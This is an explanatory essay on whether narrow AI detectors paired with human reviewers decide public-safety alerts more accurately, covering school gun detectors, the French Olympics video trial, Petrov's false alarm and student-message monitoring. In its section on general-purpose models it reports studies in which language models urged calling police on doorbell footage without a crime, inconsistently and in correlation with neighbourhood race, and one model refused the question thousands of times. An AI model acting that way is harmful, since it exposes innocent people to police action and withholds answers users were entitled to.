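# Complementarity of narrow AI and human judgment in public-safety decisions

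## The argument for pairing narrow AI with human judgment

Police forces, schools, courts, child-protection agencies and emergency call centres use computer programs to pick out possible threats, and in many of these systems a person checks the program's result before anyone acts on it. These programs are narrow AI, or task-specific systems, meaning that each was built or deployed to do one task, such as finding gun-shaped objects in video, matching a face to a list of wanted people or scoring the risk that a child will come to harm. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, handle many kinds of task and input. The usual argument for pairing narrow AI with human judgment is that software does not tire but can do only its one task, while people tire quickly but understand social situations, so each should make up for the other's failures. This is a claim about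 accuracy that can be tested against evidence.

### One camera alert

In an invented but ordinary case, a school has a camera above its main entrance and a program that searches the video for guns. This program is the detector, the automated part of the system, which turns sensor data into a score. A student walks in with a long dark object under one arm, and the detector gives the image 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The school has set the threshold at 0.80, and any higher score produces an alert, so the program sends a still picture to a monitoring room with a box drawn around the object. A reviewer there makes the human check by looking at the picture, perhaps replaying the previous half-minute, and either dismissing or confirming the alert. If the reviewer confirms it, staff lock the doors, and police officers may arrive with weapons drawn. The object is a painted wooden rifle for a school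 play that opens on Friday, and the reviewer, who has seen the posters, dismisses the alert.

Every system of this kind has four stages: detector, alert, human check and response. The detector can make two kinds of error. Suppose it scores 1,000 short clips in a year, each showing one person entering a school, and 10 of those people carry a real gun. (A real school would see far fewer guns.) The base rate, the share of all scanned cases that are real threats, is then 1%. The detector raises 20 alerts. Eight are correct, and the other 12 are false alarms, alerts with no real threat behind them. The two guns that raised no alert are misses. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 8 in 20, or 40%.

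If the school lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50, the detector might raise 50 alerts and find nine of the ten guns. Misses would fall from two to one, but false alarms would rise from 12 to 41 and precision would drop to 18%. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and only a better detector reduces both. Human review should make a low threshold easier to tolerate, provided the reviewer weeds out the false alarms.

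But a reviewer who receives only alerts cannot catch what the detector misses. A perfect reviewer would eliminate all 12 false alarms, but the two missed guns would remain undetected. A fallible reviewer might also dismiss an alert for a real gun, adding another miss.

### Four premises

The argument for the arrangement runs as follows.

1. A task-specific system can watch more than people can, for longer and more consistently.
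2. People have general social understanding, which the system lacks. They can read intent, roles, jokes, relationships and what is normal in a place, in situations they have not met before.
3. The two therefore make different errors.
4. A person who checks the system's output will catch its errors and add few of their own.

The conclusion of this argument is that the machine should detect, the person should decide, and the two together will decide more accurately than either alone. Researchers call that gain in accuracy complementarity, or synergy.

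Premise 3 does not strictly follow from premises 1 and 2, because a machine and a person with quite different abilities can still fail on the same grainy picture. Premise 3 is also of little use without premise 4. Suppose the detector and the reviewer each judge 10% of pictures wrongly, and that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Both are then wrong on 1% of pictures (0.1 × 0.1), both are right on 81%, and they disagree on 18%. If someone could always tell which of them was right, the pair would err on only 1% of pictures. If a coin toss settled each disagreement, the pair would get half of the 18% wrong, for an error rate of 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as for either alone. The gain from pairing them therefore depends entirely on knowing when to overrule the machine and when to defer to it.

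Some advocates would let the machine decide most cases by itself. In *Artificial intelligence must know when to ask for human help*, Canetti, Smith and Scheffler proposed that software score every case and pass to people those where its accuracy is doubtful or differs between groups. Under this rule, called deferral, the machine decides the remaining cases. They had content moderation in mind, where software that lacked context has flagged the Declaration of Independence as hate speech. They granted that deferral does not remove bias, but said it concentrates the potential for bias in a smaller set of decisions, which people then make using common sense. The school camera already works partly this way, since the detector alone settles every clip that scores below the threshold.

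### From air traffic control to pathology

The idea of dividing work between people and machines by what each does best is much older than gun detectors. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors listed eleven statements about what each does better. They judged machines of the day better at quick and forceful responses, repetitive routine work, brief storage of information, deductive reasoning and doing many things at once. They judged people better at improvising, long-term memory, inductive reasoning, judgment, detecting faint sights and sounds, and perceiving patterns. The full list appears in de Winter and Dodou (2011), *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

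The school has given its software the jobs of detecting things and perceiving patterns, which the 1951 Fitts list assigned to people. Fitts's group allowed for such a change, writing that they could not foresee the abilities of future machines. The modern argument still assigns routine work to the machine and judgment to the person.

The list gives some support to premises 1 and 2, but the same report gives reason to doubt premise 4. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one breaks down. They wanted operators to have active roles because activity keeps people alert, whereas a reviewer who waits for alerts has a passive role.

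Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The safety researchers Dekker and Woods went further and denied that people and computers have fixed strengths. Dekker argues that automating a task creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones designers did not anticipate. In reply, de Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good rough account of which tasks engineers hand to machines. That seems fair, but an account of what engineers automate is not evidence that the resulting human-machine pairs perform well.

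In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a partnership closer than a division of labour. He logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting figures. He proposed that computers do this clerical work while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. People would also handle very improbable situations, because he thought their combined probability was often far too large to neglect. This is an early form of premise 2. The school's reviewer handles the wooden rifle and other unusual cases that nobody thought to include in the training data.

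Licklider distinguished symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", systems that engineers had meant to automate fully and in which people remain mainly to do what engineers could not feasibly automate. The school's monitoring room fits that second description rather well, so it is not what he meant by symbiosis. He also gave computers a "clearly secondary status" in pattern-matching, and he expected the partnership to be an interim stage, lasting perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500, before machines outdid the human brain at most things.

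The White House's National Science and Technology Council made this argument in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council saw remarkable progress in narrow AI but a "broad chasm" between it and general AI. It wrote that a human-machine team can often do better than either alone, with the strengths of one compensating for the weaknesses of the other. In chess, for example, a weaker computer with a human teammate could often beat a stronger computer. In its other example, software looking for cancer in images of lymph nodes had an error rate of 7.5% and a human pathologist 3.5%, but the two combined had an error rate of 0.5%.

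Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, entered their software in a competition with 130 test slides, and the organisers had one pathologist examine the same slides. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen slide without it. The software scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the combination 0.995. The "error rates" are these figures subtracted from 1, so 0.5% is not the share of slides that the combination misdiagnosed.

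Wang and colleagues found that the software's errors and the pathologist's were not strongly correlated. This is good evidence for premise 3, although it comes from only one pathologist. It is not evidence for premise 4, because the pathologist judged the slides independently and the researchers combined the two sets of predictions afterwards. The reviewer at the school has to confirm or dismiss a machine's alerts, and nobody in the study did that.

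The pair's advantage was also short-lived. Two years later, *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) listed a software ensemble from Harvard and MIT that scored an AUC of 0.994 on the same test without a pathologist, almost exactly the human-machine pair's score. Perhaps a pathologist could have improved on that system too, but only by very little. Whether a pair beats its better member depends on how good each member is at the time, and software can improve quickly.

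### Petrov's decision

The standard example in favour of a human check is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's decision on the night of 26 September 1983. Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow and had to validate any missile warning from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov judged the alert false and reported a malfunction. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies the most likely cause as sunlight reflected into the satellite's infrared sensors by high clouds above a Montana missile field. The case has all four stages: a satellite system as detector, a siren and a red screen as the alert, Petrov as the reviewer, and possible nuclear retaliation as the response.

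Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. That judgment about intent is a clear instance of premise 2. He described other grounds thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which struck him as suspiciously clean, and radar operators had told him that they saw no missiles. He put the odds at 50-50 and was never certain that the alarm was false. He also thought that any of his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported the alarm up the chain if they had been on shift.

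Petrov's case shows that a person can correctly overrule a machine's high-confidence warning by using knowledge the machine couldn't use, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Testing whether premise 4 holds for warning officers in general would require a record of true and false alerts and how each officer responded to them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* treats Petrov as a favourable example but cautions against extrapolating from a "sample size of one", and adds that nobody knows how often warning systems worked well and raised no false alarm. If Petrov was right about his colleagues, the typical reviewer in that bunker would have followed the machine.

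Similar reasoning has also gone badly wrong. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army privates at a radar station on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft heading for the island and reported it. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, on his second day of training, told them not to worry because he believed the aircraft were American B-17 bombers due from the West Coast. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler relied on background knowledge about what was likely when he dismissed the alarm.

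Human judgment may also get credit that belongs partly to a second source of evidence. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape at a US command centre, and missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike. Forden and colleagues report that US leaders discovered the error when they looked at the raw satellite data and found no launches. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a Trident missile, and Russia's leaders probably held back in part because their satellites showed no launches from American land-based missile fields. After Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same fields from a different angle. Petrov could check with radar operators, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. The reviewer at the school, who has one still picture from the same camera that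 triggered the alert, may have no comparable second source.

### Accuracy, accountability and dignity

Accuracy, accountability and dignity are separate reasons for involving a person in these decisions, though people often conflate them. Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision to send armed officers into a school and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The National Science and Technology Council listed accountability, justice and fairness among the concerns that arise when AI replaces officials in consequential decisions. The argument from dignity is that the authorities owe a person under suspicion a decision by another human being, who can listen to an explanation and consider that person as an individual.

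The arguments from accuracy, accountability and dignity can support different conclusions if the facts change. If the detector alone made fewer errors than the detector with a reviewer, the accuracy argument would favour removing the reviewer. Accountability would still require a responsible human, though perhaps only a named official who approved the threshold and answers for the results without looking at any alerts. Dignity would still require someone to consider the student with the wooden rifle, even if that led to a few more mistakes. A second camera might improve accuracy as much as a reviewer does, but it would do nothing for accountability or dignity. Legal duties of human review can rest on any of these reasons, but the four premises concern only accuracy.

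An agency may add a human reviewer so that somebody is answerable, then present the review as a safeguard against error without testing whether the reviewer can catch mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a person who had little chance of preventing it. Petrov faced similar trouble even though he was right. According to Forden and colleagues, he believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat because they would not admit that the military had rushed flawed hardware into service. He told the BBC that the official reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook.

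## What a task-specific detector can and cannot tell

Premise 1 is that a task-specific system can watch more than people can, for longer and more consistently. The claim about quantity is hard to dispute. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 security cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of France's trial of automated video analysis around the 2024 Olympics. If fifty operators worked at once, each would have 1,400 cameras. Nobody will watch most of that footage live unless software picks out the parts worth watching. Whether it picks the right parts depends on what it measures, which is usually much simpler than whether something is a threat.

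### Face matchers

Police use face matchers to look for wanted people in crowds. The program finds a face in the image, crops it and straightens it. A neural network then turns the cropped face into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Engineers have trained the network on large collections of photographs so that two pictures of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, while pictures of different people usually don't. Finally the program compares the new vector with the stored vector for each person on the list. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

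similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each face had two numbers instead of 512, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would both have length 1, so their similarity would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If the police set the threshold at 0.70, this pair would raise an alert.

A face-recognition score measures how alike two pictures are. The probability that they show the same person also depends on how many people walk past the camera and how many of them are on the watchlist. False matches have led to wrongful arrests, but even a correct match leaves out most of what an officer needs to know. It doesn't show whether a judge has withdrawn the warrant or whether the person is threatening someone, because the system compares only faces.

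### Gun detectors

A visual gun detector analyzes single frames of video. A neural network draws boxes around objects in the frame and gives each box a label, such as "handgun", and a score. Some products also use posture, such as an arm held straight out, or wait until the object has appeared in several frames. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes software from Omnilert, a Virginia company that says more than 600 schools have it. The software works with a school's existing cameras, and Omnilert's staff review each alert before school security receives it.

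Such a detector can go wrong in two ways. It can label the wrong object as a gun, as Omnilert's software did with a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. It can also identify the shape correctly when there is no danger. Education Week (2025) reported that one school district had received weapon alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard rifle. Better training images should reduce errors like the Doritos bag but would do little about the colour guard rifle, since even a perfect detector of rifle shapes would flag it. Judging the danger requires knowing whether the object can fire, who is carrying it and why, and a single frame rarely shows any of that.

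### Behaviour detectors

Detecting "behaviour" covers tasks of very different difficulty. For an intrusion alert, the program has to find a person in the picture and check whether their outline overlaps a zone an operator drew. A fall detector looks for a body lying at ground level, so a sunbather could also trigger it. Detecting a fight is harder because the program has to estimate where each body's joints are, connect them into a stick figure and compare the figure's movements with recorded examples of violence.

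The German city of Mannheim has been testing software of this last type since 2018. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Society use the city's cameras to train it to detect hitting, kicking and strangling. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*, officers at first switched the feature off because it flagged so many movements, and later versions flagged hugs as strangling. Real scuffles were rare, so police officers staged fights in front of the cameras to produce training videos.

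Markus Müller of Fraunhofer did not think the hugs were necessarily a problem. A stranger might hug someone from behind against their will, he said, so the police should look and decide. He is right that some hugs are assaults, but by leaving the decision to the police he concedes that movement alone doesn't settle the matter. Two old friends can produce the same pair of stick figures as an attacker and a victim. The difference is whether the people know each other and whether both want the hug. Stick figures also leave out faces and clothing, which protects privacy but removes clues a passer-by would use, such as a frightened expression.

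Hamburg is testing the same software on a square called Hansaplatz. According to the trade magazine Euro Security, it looks for hitting, kicking, pushing and groups of onlookers forming, and staff at the local police station decide whether an alert shows a dangerous situation. Onlookers can also gather for harmless reasons, such as to watch a street musician. Schabacher and Spallinger (2025), in *Human Activity Recognition*, connect the detection of deviant behaviour with the question of which public order the authorities want to maintain or create. Camera footage cannot settle that question, and the answer differs between a football terrace and a hospital corridor.

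The hugs show how such a detector fails, but neither city has yet produced figures that would show how often the software is right. The state extended the Mannheim project to the end of 2026 to make the software ready for the market, according to papers of the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament. The final evaluation, in which scientists will take part, is due in early 2027, according to an earlier Landtag paper.

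### The French results by type of event

France has published the most useful comparison of detection tasks. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyze security footage in real time at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until the end of March 2025. The Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part, and an evaluation committee (the Comité d'évaluation) collected their results.

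| Event | Alerts recorded | Common causes of error |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden zone | SNCF: 893, of which 233 false. RATP: 1,546, of which 324 false | Perspective, shadows, branches, insects |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police: 21, none false | Slow or turning vehicles when the video skipped |
| Dense crowd | Paris police: 401, of which 42 false. RATP: 346, of which 41 false | Camera height, bodies hiding one another |
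| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police: 2, none false | Groups walking the same way at a normal pace |
| Abandoned object | SNCF: 270, of which 168 false. RATP: 193, of which 151 false | Station furniture, puddles, owner out of view |
| Gun | Cannes only, no separate count | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs |
| Fire | Paris police: 7, of which 3 false | Car lights, illuminated signs, sunlight on fountains |
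| Person on the ground after a fall | Dropped by the Paris police after early tests | People lying down on purpose, similar-sized objects, the pavement |

The software did best with events defined by place, direction or number. It did badly with abandoned objects because a suitcase is abandoned only if its owner has left it, so the program has to work out a relation between a person and a thing. It sometimes missed an owner who was sitting just outside the frame or wearing clothes the colour of the floor. At other times it sent no alert about a bag that really was abandoned, because another traveller had stopped beside it and the software could not tell one person from another. It even flagged people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people, as objects. Not every failure involved social relations, since the software also confused fire with headlights.

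The committee also separated technical false alarms, in which the software was wrong, from operational ones, in which it correctly detected something that nobody needed to know about, such as maintenance workers on a closed stretch of track. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, 81 were for cleaning equipment and only 21 were useful. RATP counted 1,222 correct alerts for people in forbidden zones and judged 11 of them operationally relevant. The software was therefore good at finding people in these zones, but almost none of those people were a threat. In Cannes, officials considered it progress that a later version detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol and a toy gun won at a fair.

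The trials also cast doubt on the word "consistently" in premise 1. Technicians had set up the cameras in fine weather, and when heavy rain came at the start of the Olympics, operators had to switch off some of the detectors for a time. Extra furniture at the Gare du Nord set off false alarms. The software did much worse at night, and after someone knocked a camera out of position, it kept checking the wrong area. Boredom doesn't affect software, but the weather can change its error rate without anyone noticing. Cannes improved its results between its film festival in May and its Christmas market by choosing lower cameras and adjusting the settings with the supplier, so some of the early errors came from poor preparation.

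The larger gap in the evidence is about events the software missed. To count these, people must watch at least a sample of the same footage and note what the software failed to report. The committee asked for this several times, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. The table therefore describes the software's alerts but gives almost no information about the events it missed. A review by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it.

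### The Hempfield sensor

A camera cannot detect a pistol under a coat. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, tried to address this with Wi-AI, a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals. Small sensors near a school entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb the radio waves, and software looks for patterns associated with weapons. TribLive reported that Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had the system at five doorways, and that the company's laboratory tests had shown 95% accuracy and a 4% false-positive rate. Even at that rate, there would be about 40 false alarms for every 1,000 unarmed students who walked in.

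TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield had switched the system off after it kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said that the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. That is a fair point about what the company had promised, but it also shows how little a school can learn from a laboratory figure. The French committee likewise found that results in stations and streets differed from those in preliminary testing.

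Education Week (2026) reported that many districts with the most popular weapon detectors also had repeated false alarms from spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles, and that no federal agency tracks the use of such systems. The new sensor at Hempfield uses radio echoes, which give information about things under clothing but don't show what an object looks like. According to StateScoop, CurvePoint had tuned it to people and guns and was still working on knives. Even a perfect version would presumably flag an off-duty police officer's pistol just as it would an attacker's.

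### Degrees of breadth

Narrowness is a matter of degree, and many of the risk scores that courts and child-protection agencies use are narrower than any of these detectors. They come from simple statistical models that hardly look like artificial intelligence. Each model takes a fixed list of facts from the records, such as a person's age and number of earlier arrests, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A fact that is not on the list, such as a grandmother having moved in to look after a child, cannot change the score.

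People can also put general-purpose models to narrow use. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, on short clips of surveillance footage. One prompt required the model to pick one of 14 classes, including burglary, fighting, arrest, shoplifting and "normal", and to add a description of no more than 40 words. Under such a prompt, the model has to label two brothers wrestling on a lawn as "fighting" or "normal", although it might otherwise have written a sensible paragraph about why they were probably brothers. A system can therefore be narrow because of how engineers built it or because of what users ask it, and the first problem can be fixed only with a more capable system.

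### The objection from general-purpose models

The contrast between machines and people in premises 1 and 2 may be out of date. A general-purpose model can describe a whole scene, read the theatre poster on the wall behind the student with the wooden rifle, and follow a conversation about the play, so a school could let it judge the alert, or at least check the gun detector's work before a person has to.

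AI models can predict social norms well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 everyday situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, which 555 Americans had rated for appropriateness. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each situation, and its estimates were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings. Three later models beat between 96% and 99% of the participants. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are really estimating a shared standard, which seems partly right. The models also made some odd mistakes, and tended to make them on the same situations. GPT-4.5 estimated a rating of 3 out of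 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated at nearly 8.

This knowledge is much weaker for differences between places. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size and poorly predicted which societies would disapprove of which behaviors. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers prompted them in Arabic. The norms that matter for a school alert are even more local, such as what this drama club does on Fridays, and someone would have to supply them to the model.

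Knowing a norm is also different from knowing what to do when someone seems to break it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared how people and language models expect bystanders to react to breaches of social norms, and the models expected more intervention and punishment. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) found something similar with video in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They showed three models 928 clips from Amazon Ring doorbell cameras and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They ran each prompt three times per clip, which gave 2,784 answers.

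| Model | "Yes, a crime is happening" | "Yes, call the police" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 109 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0 | 1,284 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 337 | 1,237 |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 2,246 times, so its low count isn't evidence of restraint. Human annotators found a theft or break-in in 365 of the 928 clips, about 39%. Some of the mismatch between the columns is defensible, since a careful neighbour might call the police without being sure of a crime. But the models also treated clips of similar activities differently, and their advice correlated with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, which the prompts hadn't mentioned. In one clip, a visitor was waiting at the door for an answer. GPT-4 answered one prompt by saying that no crime was taking place and the other by saying that the police should come. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of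 such errors, still uses this clip as its example. All three models are long out of date, so the counts are weak evidence of what current models would do.

More recent tests still find a tendency to overreact. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could respond at the right moment as a video unfolded, for example when a crime became detectable in surveillance footage. Models lost points for every second of delay and every needless repetition, and the best scored 46.59 out of 100. Models designed to answer questions about finished videos responded too often, while those designed for live video tended to miss events or respond late. Most of the twelve were small, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. Cui and colleagues also improved a small model on several of the tasks by training it for them, so this weakness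 is probably not permanent. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test on household hazards, the highest-scoring models also gave many premature warnings.

Plain visual mistakes are now fairly rare in the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. When it had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, it scored 92.4%, and the next four models scored between 80.5% and 86.9%. About 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning time helped little with these. One Google model gained 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions when it reasoned for longer, but only 3 on visual ones.

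Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best model beats a single person on a single try. Nobody gave people the repeated test, but if a person's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would mean getting four such questions in a row right only 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes models look worse than they would on ordinary pictures. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and verbal ones, while models did the reverse. This finding is the most relevant to the argument for pairing because it gives some support to premise 3, the claim that people and machines make different errors.

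It is less clear whether a second model would make a good checker, since two models may fail on the same pictures. In *HumanVQA* (2026), at least 85% of people correctly answered 518 of the image questions. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, and only two were missed by nine or more of the models, which suggests that another model will often get right what the first got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is less encouraging. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models had failed 461 of its 2,876 visual questions on all three attempts. Neither test used pictures from school cameras, so the safest course for a school would be to measure how often both models fail on pictures from its own.

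### What a better model does not change

The limits described so far are limits of ability, and they are shrinking. A model that miscounts mugs this year may well count them correctly next year. Other limits come from the input a system receives and what people allow it to do, and better models do not change these.

A detector's most obvious limit is missing input. If the owner of a suitcase is standing just outside the frame, no analysis of the frame will find them. A camera without a microphone doesn't record whether two boys are laughing or shouting. Adding a second camera or a microphone might help, as might waiting a few more seconds, if there is time.

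Often the system has no access to existing information that would settle the question. The drama club's rehearsal schedule would explain the wooden rifle, and a duty roster would explain the soldiers in Cannes. A general-purpose model connected to such records might dismiss these alerts as well as any reviewer. Whether to connect one depends more on privacy and cost than on technology. The French trials used software that could not identify people, which is why it lost track of who had left a bag. Human reviewers can also lack the information they need. A monitor at a security company's headquarters has not seen the posters in the school corridor and may have no more information about the rifle than the software has.

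The remaining limit is that a detector lacks the authority to investigate. A teacher can stop the student and ask to see the rifle, and a police officer can, within the law, search a bag. These steps produce new evidence, which is often better than further study of the picture. The Comité d'évaluation describes the French software as an aid to decisions and in no case a substitute for people. Lawmakers could one day give a machine more authority than that, but greater accuracy would not do so by itself.

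A weaker version of Premise 1 holds. Software can apply one fixed test to far more footage than people can watch, at any hour, but its accuracy is steady only while conditions stay close to those it was set up for. Its alerts are most useful when anyone who meets the test is almost certainly in danger, such as a passenger who has climbed down onto a railway track. A rifle shape or an arm around a neck is much weaker evidence of danger, so a person still has to find out what is happening.

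## What human social understanding adds, and how reliable it is

A person who receives an alert may have knowledge about it that the detector lacks. A caseworker who has visited a family may know a fact missing from the records, such as that a violent partner has moved out. A teacher may recognise that an alarming message is a song lyric and so interpret it differently. A caretaker may know what is normal in a place, such as that art students carry craft knives on Tuesdays. Premise 2 groups extra facts, interpretation and local norms as "general social understanding", but a reviewer can easily have one without the others. For example, someone in another state might recognise the lyric but not know about the craft knives.

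### The broken-leg case

The best-known example of an extra fact comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, a sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. It gives a probability of 0.90, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick with the equation. Broken legs are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it, but anyone can infer that one will probably keep the professor at home.

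In a broken-leg case, a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the model does not use. Meehl's example is unusually clear because a doctor can confirm the fracture, and the fracture almost certainly changes the professor's plans. A reviewer's feeling that a student "didn't sound serious" can't be confirmed in the same way, and it is a less certain guide to what the student will do.

Meehl warned that people see far more of these exceptions than exist. In a 1989 review with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he concluded that clinicians who can overrule a formula whenever they like do so too often and introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a formula is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrules it in 15. If five of those are real exceptions and the formula was right about the other ten, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, though the reviewer may well remember the five successes. Judges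 and child-protection workers run the same risk when they overrule a score.

### Monitoring students' messages

School monitoring of students' writing is a hard test for premise 2, because the same words can be a threat, a joke or an essay. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reported that thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to search school accounts and devices for signs that students might hurt themselves or others. Many of these products may not include a human check by the supplier. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that provide such monitoring. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock and ten said they used AI to flag students' activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the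 results.

Gaggle uses human reviewers, and *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022) described how they worked. Software that relied largely on keywords flagged a message, a file or a piece of homework. A contractor working from home looked at it and either dismissed it or passed it on. The company's safety team then decided whether to call or email the school, where officials decided what to do, sometimes with the police. Knowledge of the student therefore came in only when the alert reached the school.

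Gaggle had as many as 600 contractors, paid about $10 an hour, and former reviewers described pressure to get through 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. None of the contractors Keierleber interviewed had worked in school safety or mental health. A company spokeswoman replied that they were only "the very, very first pass" and forwarded anything doubtful. The chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that some people simply aren't fast decision-makers, and pointed out that Gaggle used "U.S.-cultured reviewers" instead of outsourcing to countries such as India.

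Cultural knowledge does help reviewers. The University of Queensland (2025) described a study of social media moderators in India who judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, at about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift. They had 15 to 20 seconds for each, which is still more than Gaggle's quota allowed. An American reviewer will catch slang and references that a foreign one might miss. But a reviewer who grew up in the same country as the students still won't know whether two of them are friends, or whether one of them makes jokes like this every day.

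Remote reviewers can still do useful work when the text alone is enough to judge. Former moderators said the software routinely flagged essays on *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which a reviewer can recognise as schoolwork without knowing the student. One estimated from memory that 99% of what he saw was harmless.

### How many alerts mattered

The most useful count comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where Lurye reported that Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. By the officials' judgment, precision was a little over a third. If Gaggle's reviewers checked these alerts as the company describes, they let through nearly two non-issues for every alert that mattered. The count cannot be used to measure the officials' accuracy, because their judgments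 are the standard it relies on, and it does not cover threats that raised no alert.

One of the Lawrence false alarms is close to a broken-leg case. Gaggle flagged pictures by students in a photography class as nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so officials could not check them there. The alarm was easy to disprove, but the evidence had to come from the students under suspicion, some of whom had copies on their own devices.

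Other districts have published less informative figures. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Officials evidently took many alerts seriously, but the figures don't show whether they were right to. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the total, were the subject of an alert within a year, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, perhaps because its students had more troubles or wrote more fiction. A school official there called in one girl over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school in the district said that even minor alerts gave her a chance to meet students she did not know, which is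 a real benefit but doesn't show that the alerts were accurate.

The software also finds things that people close to a student have missed. Lawrence officials said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A former Gaggle employee told Keierleber that schools had thanked the company for alerts about students "they would never expect to be suffering". Even teachers who see a student every day can also be confident and wrong about how that student is doing.

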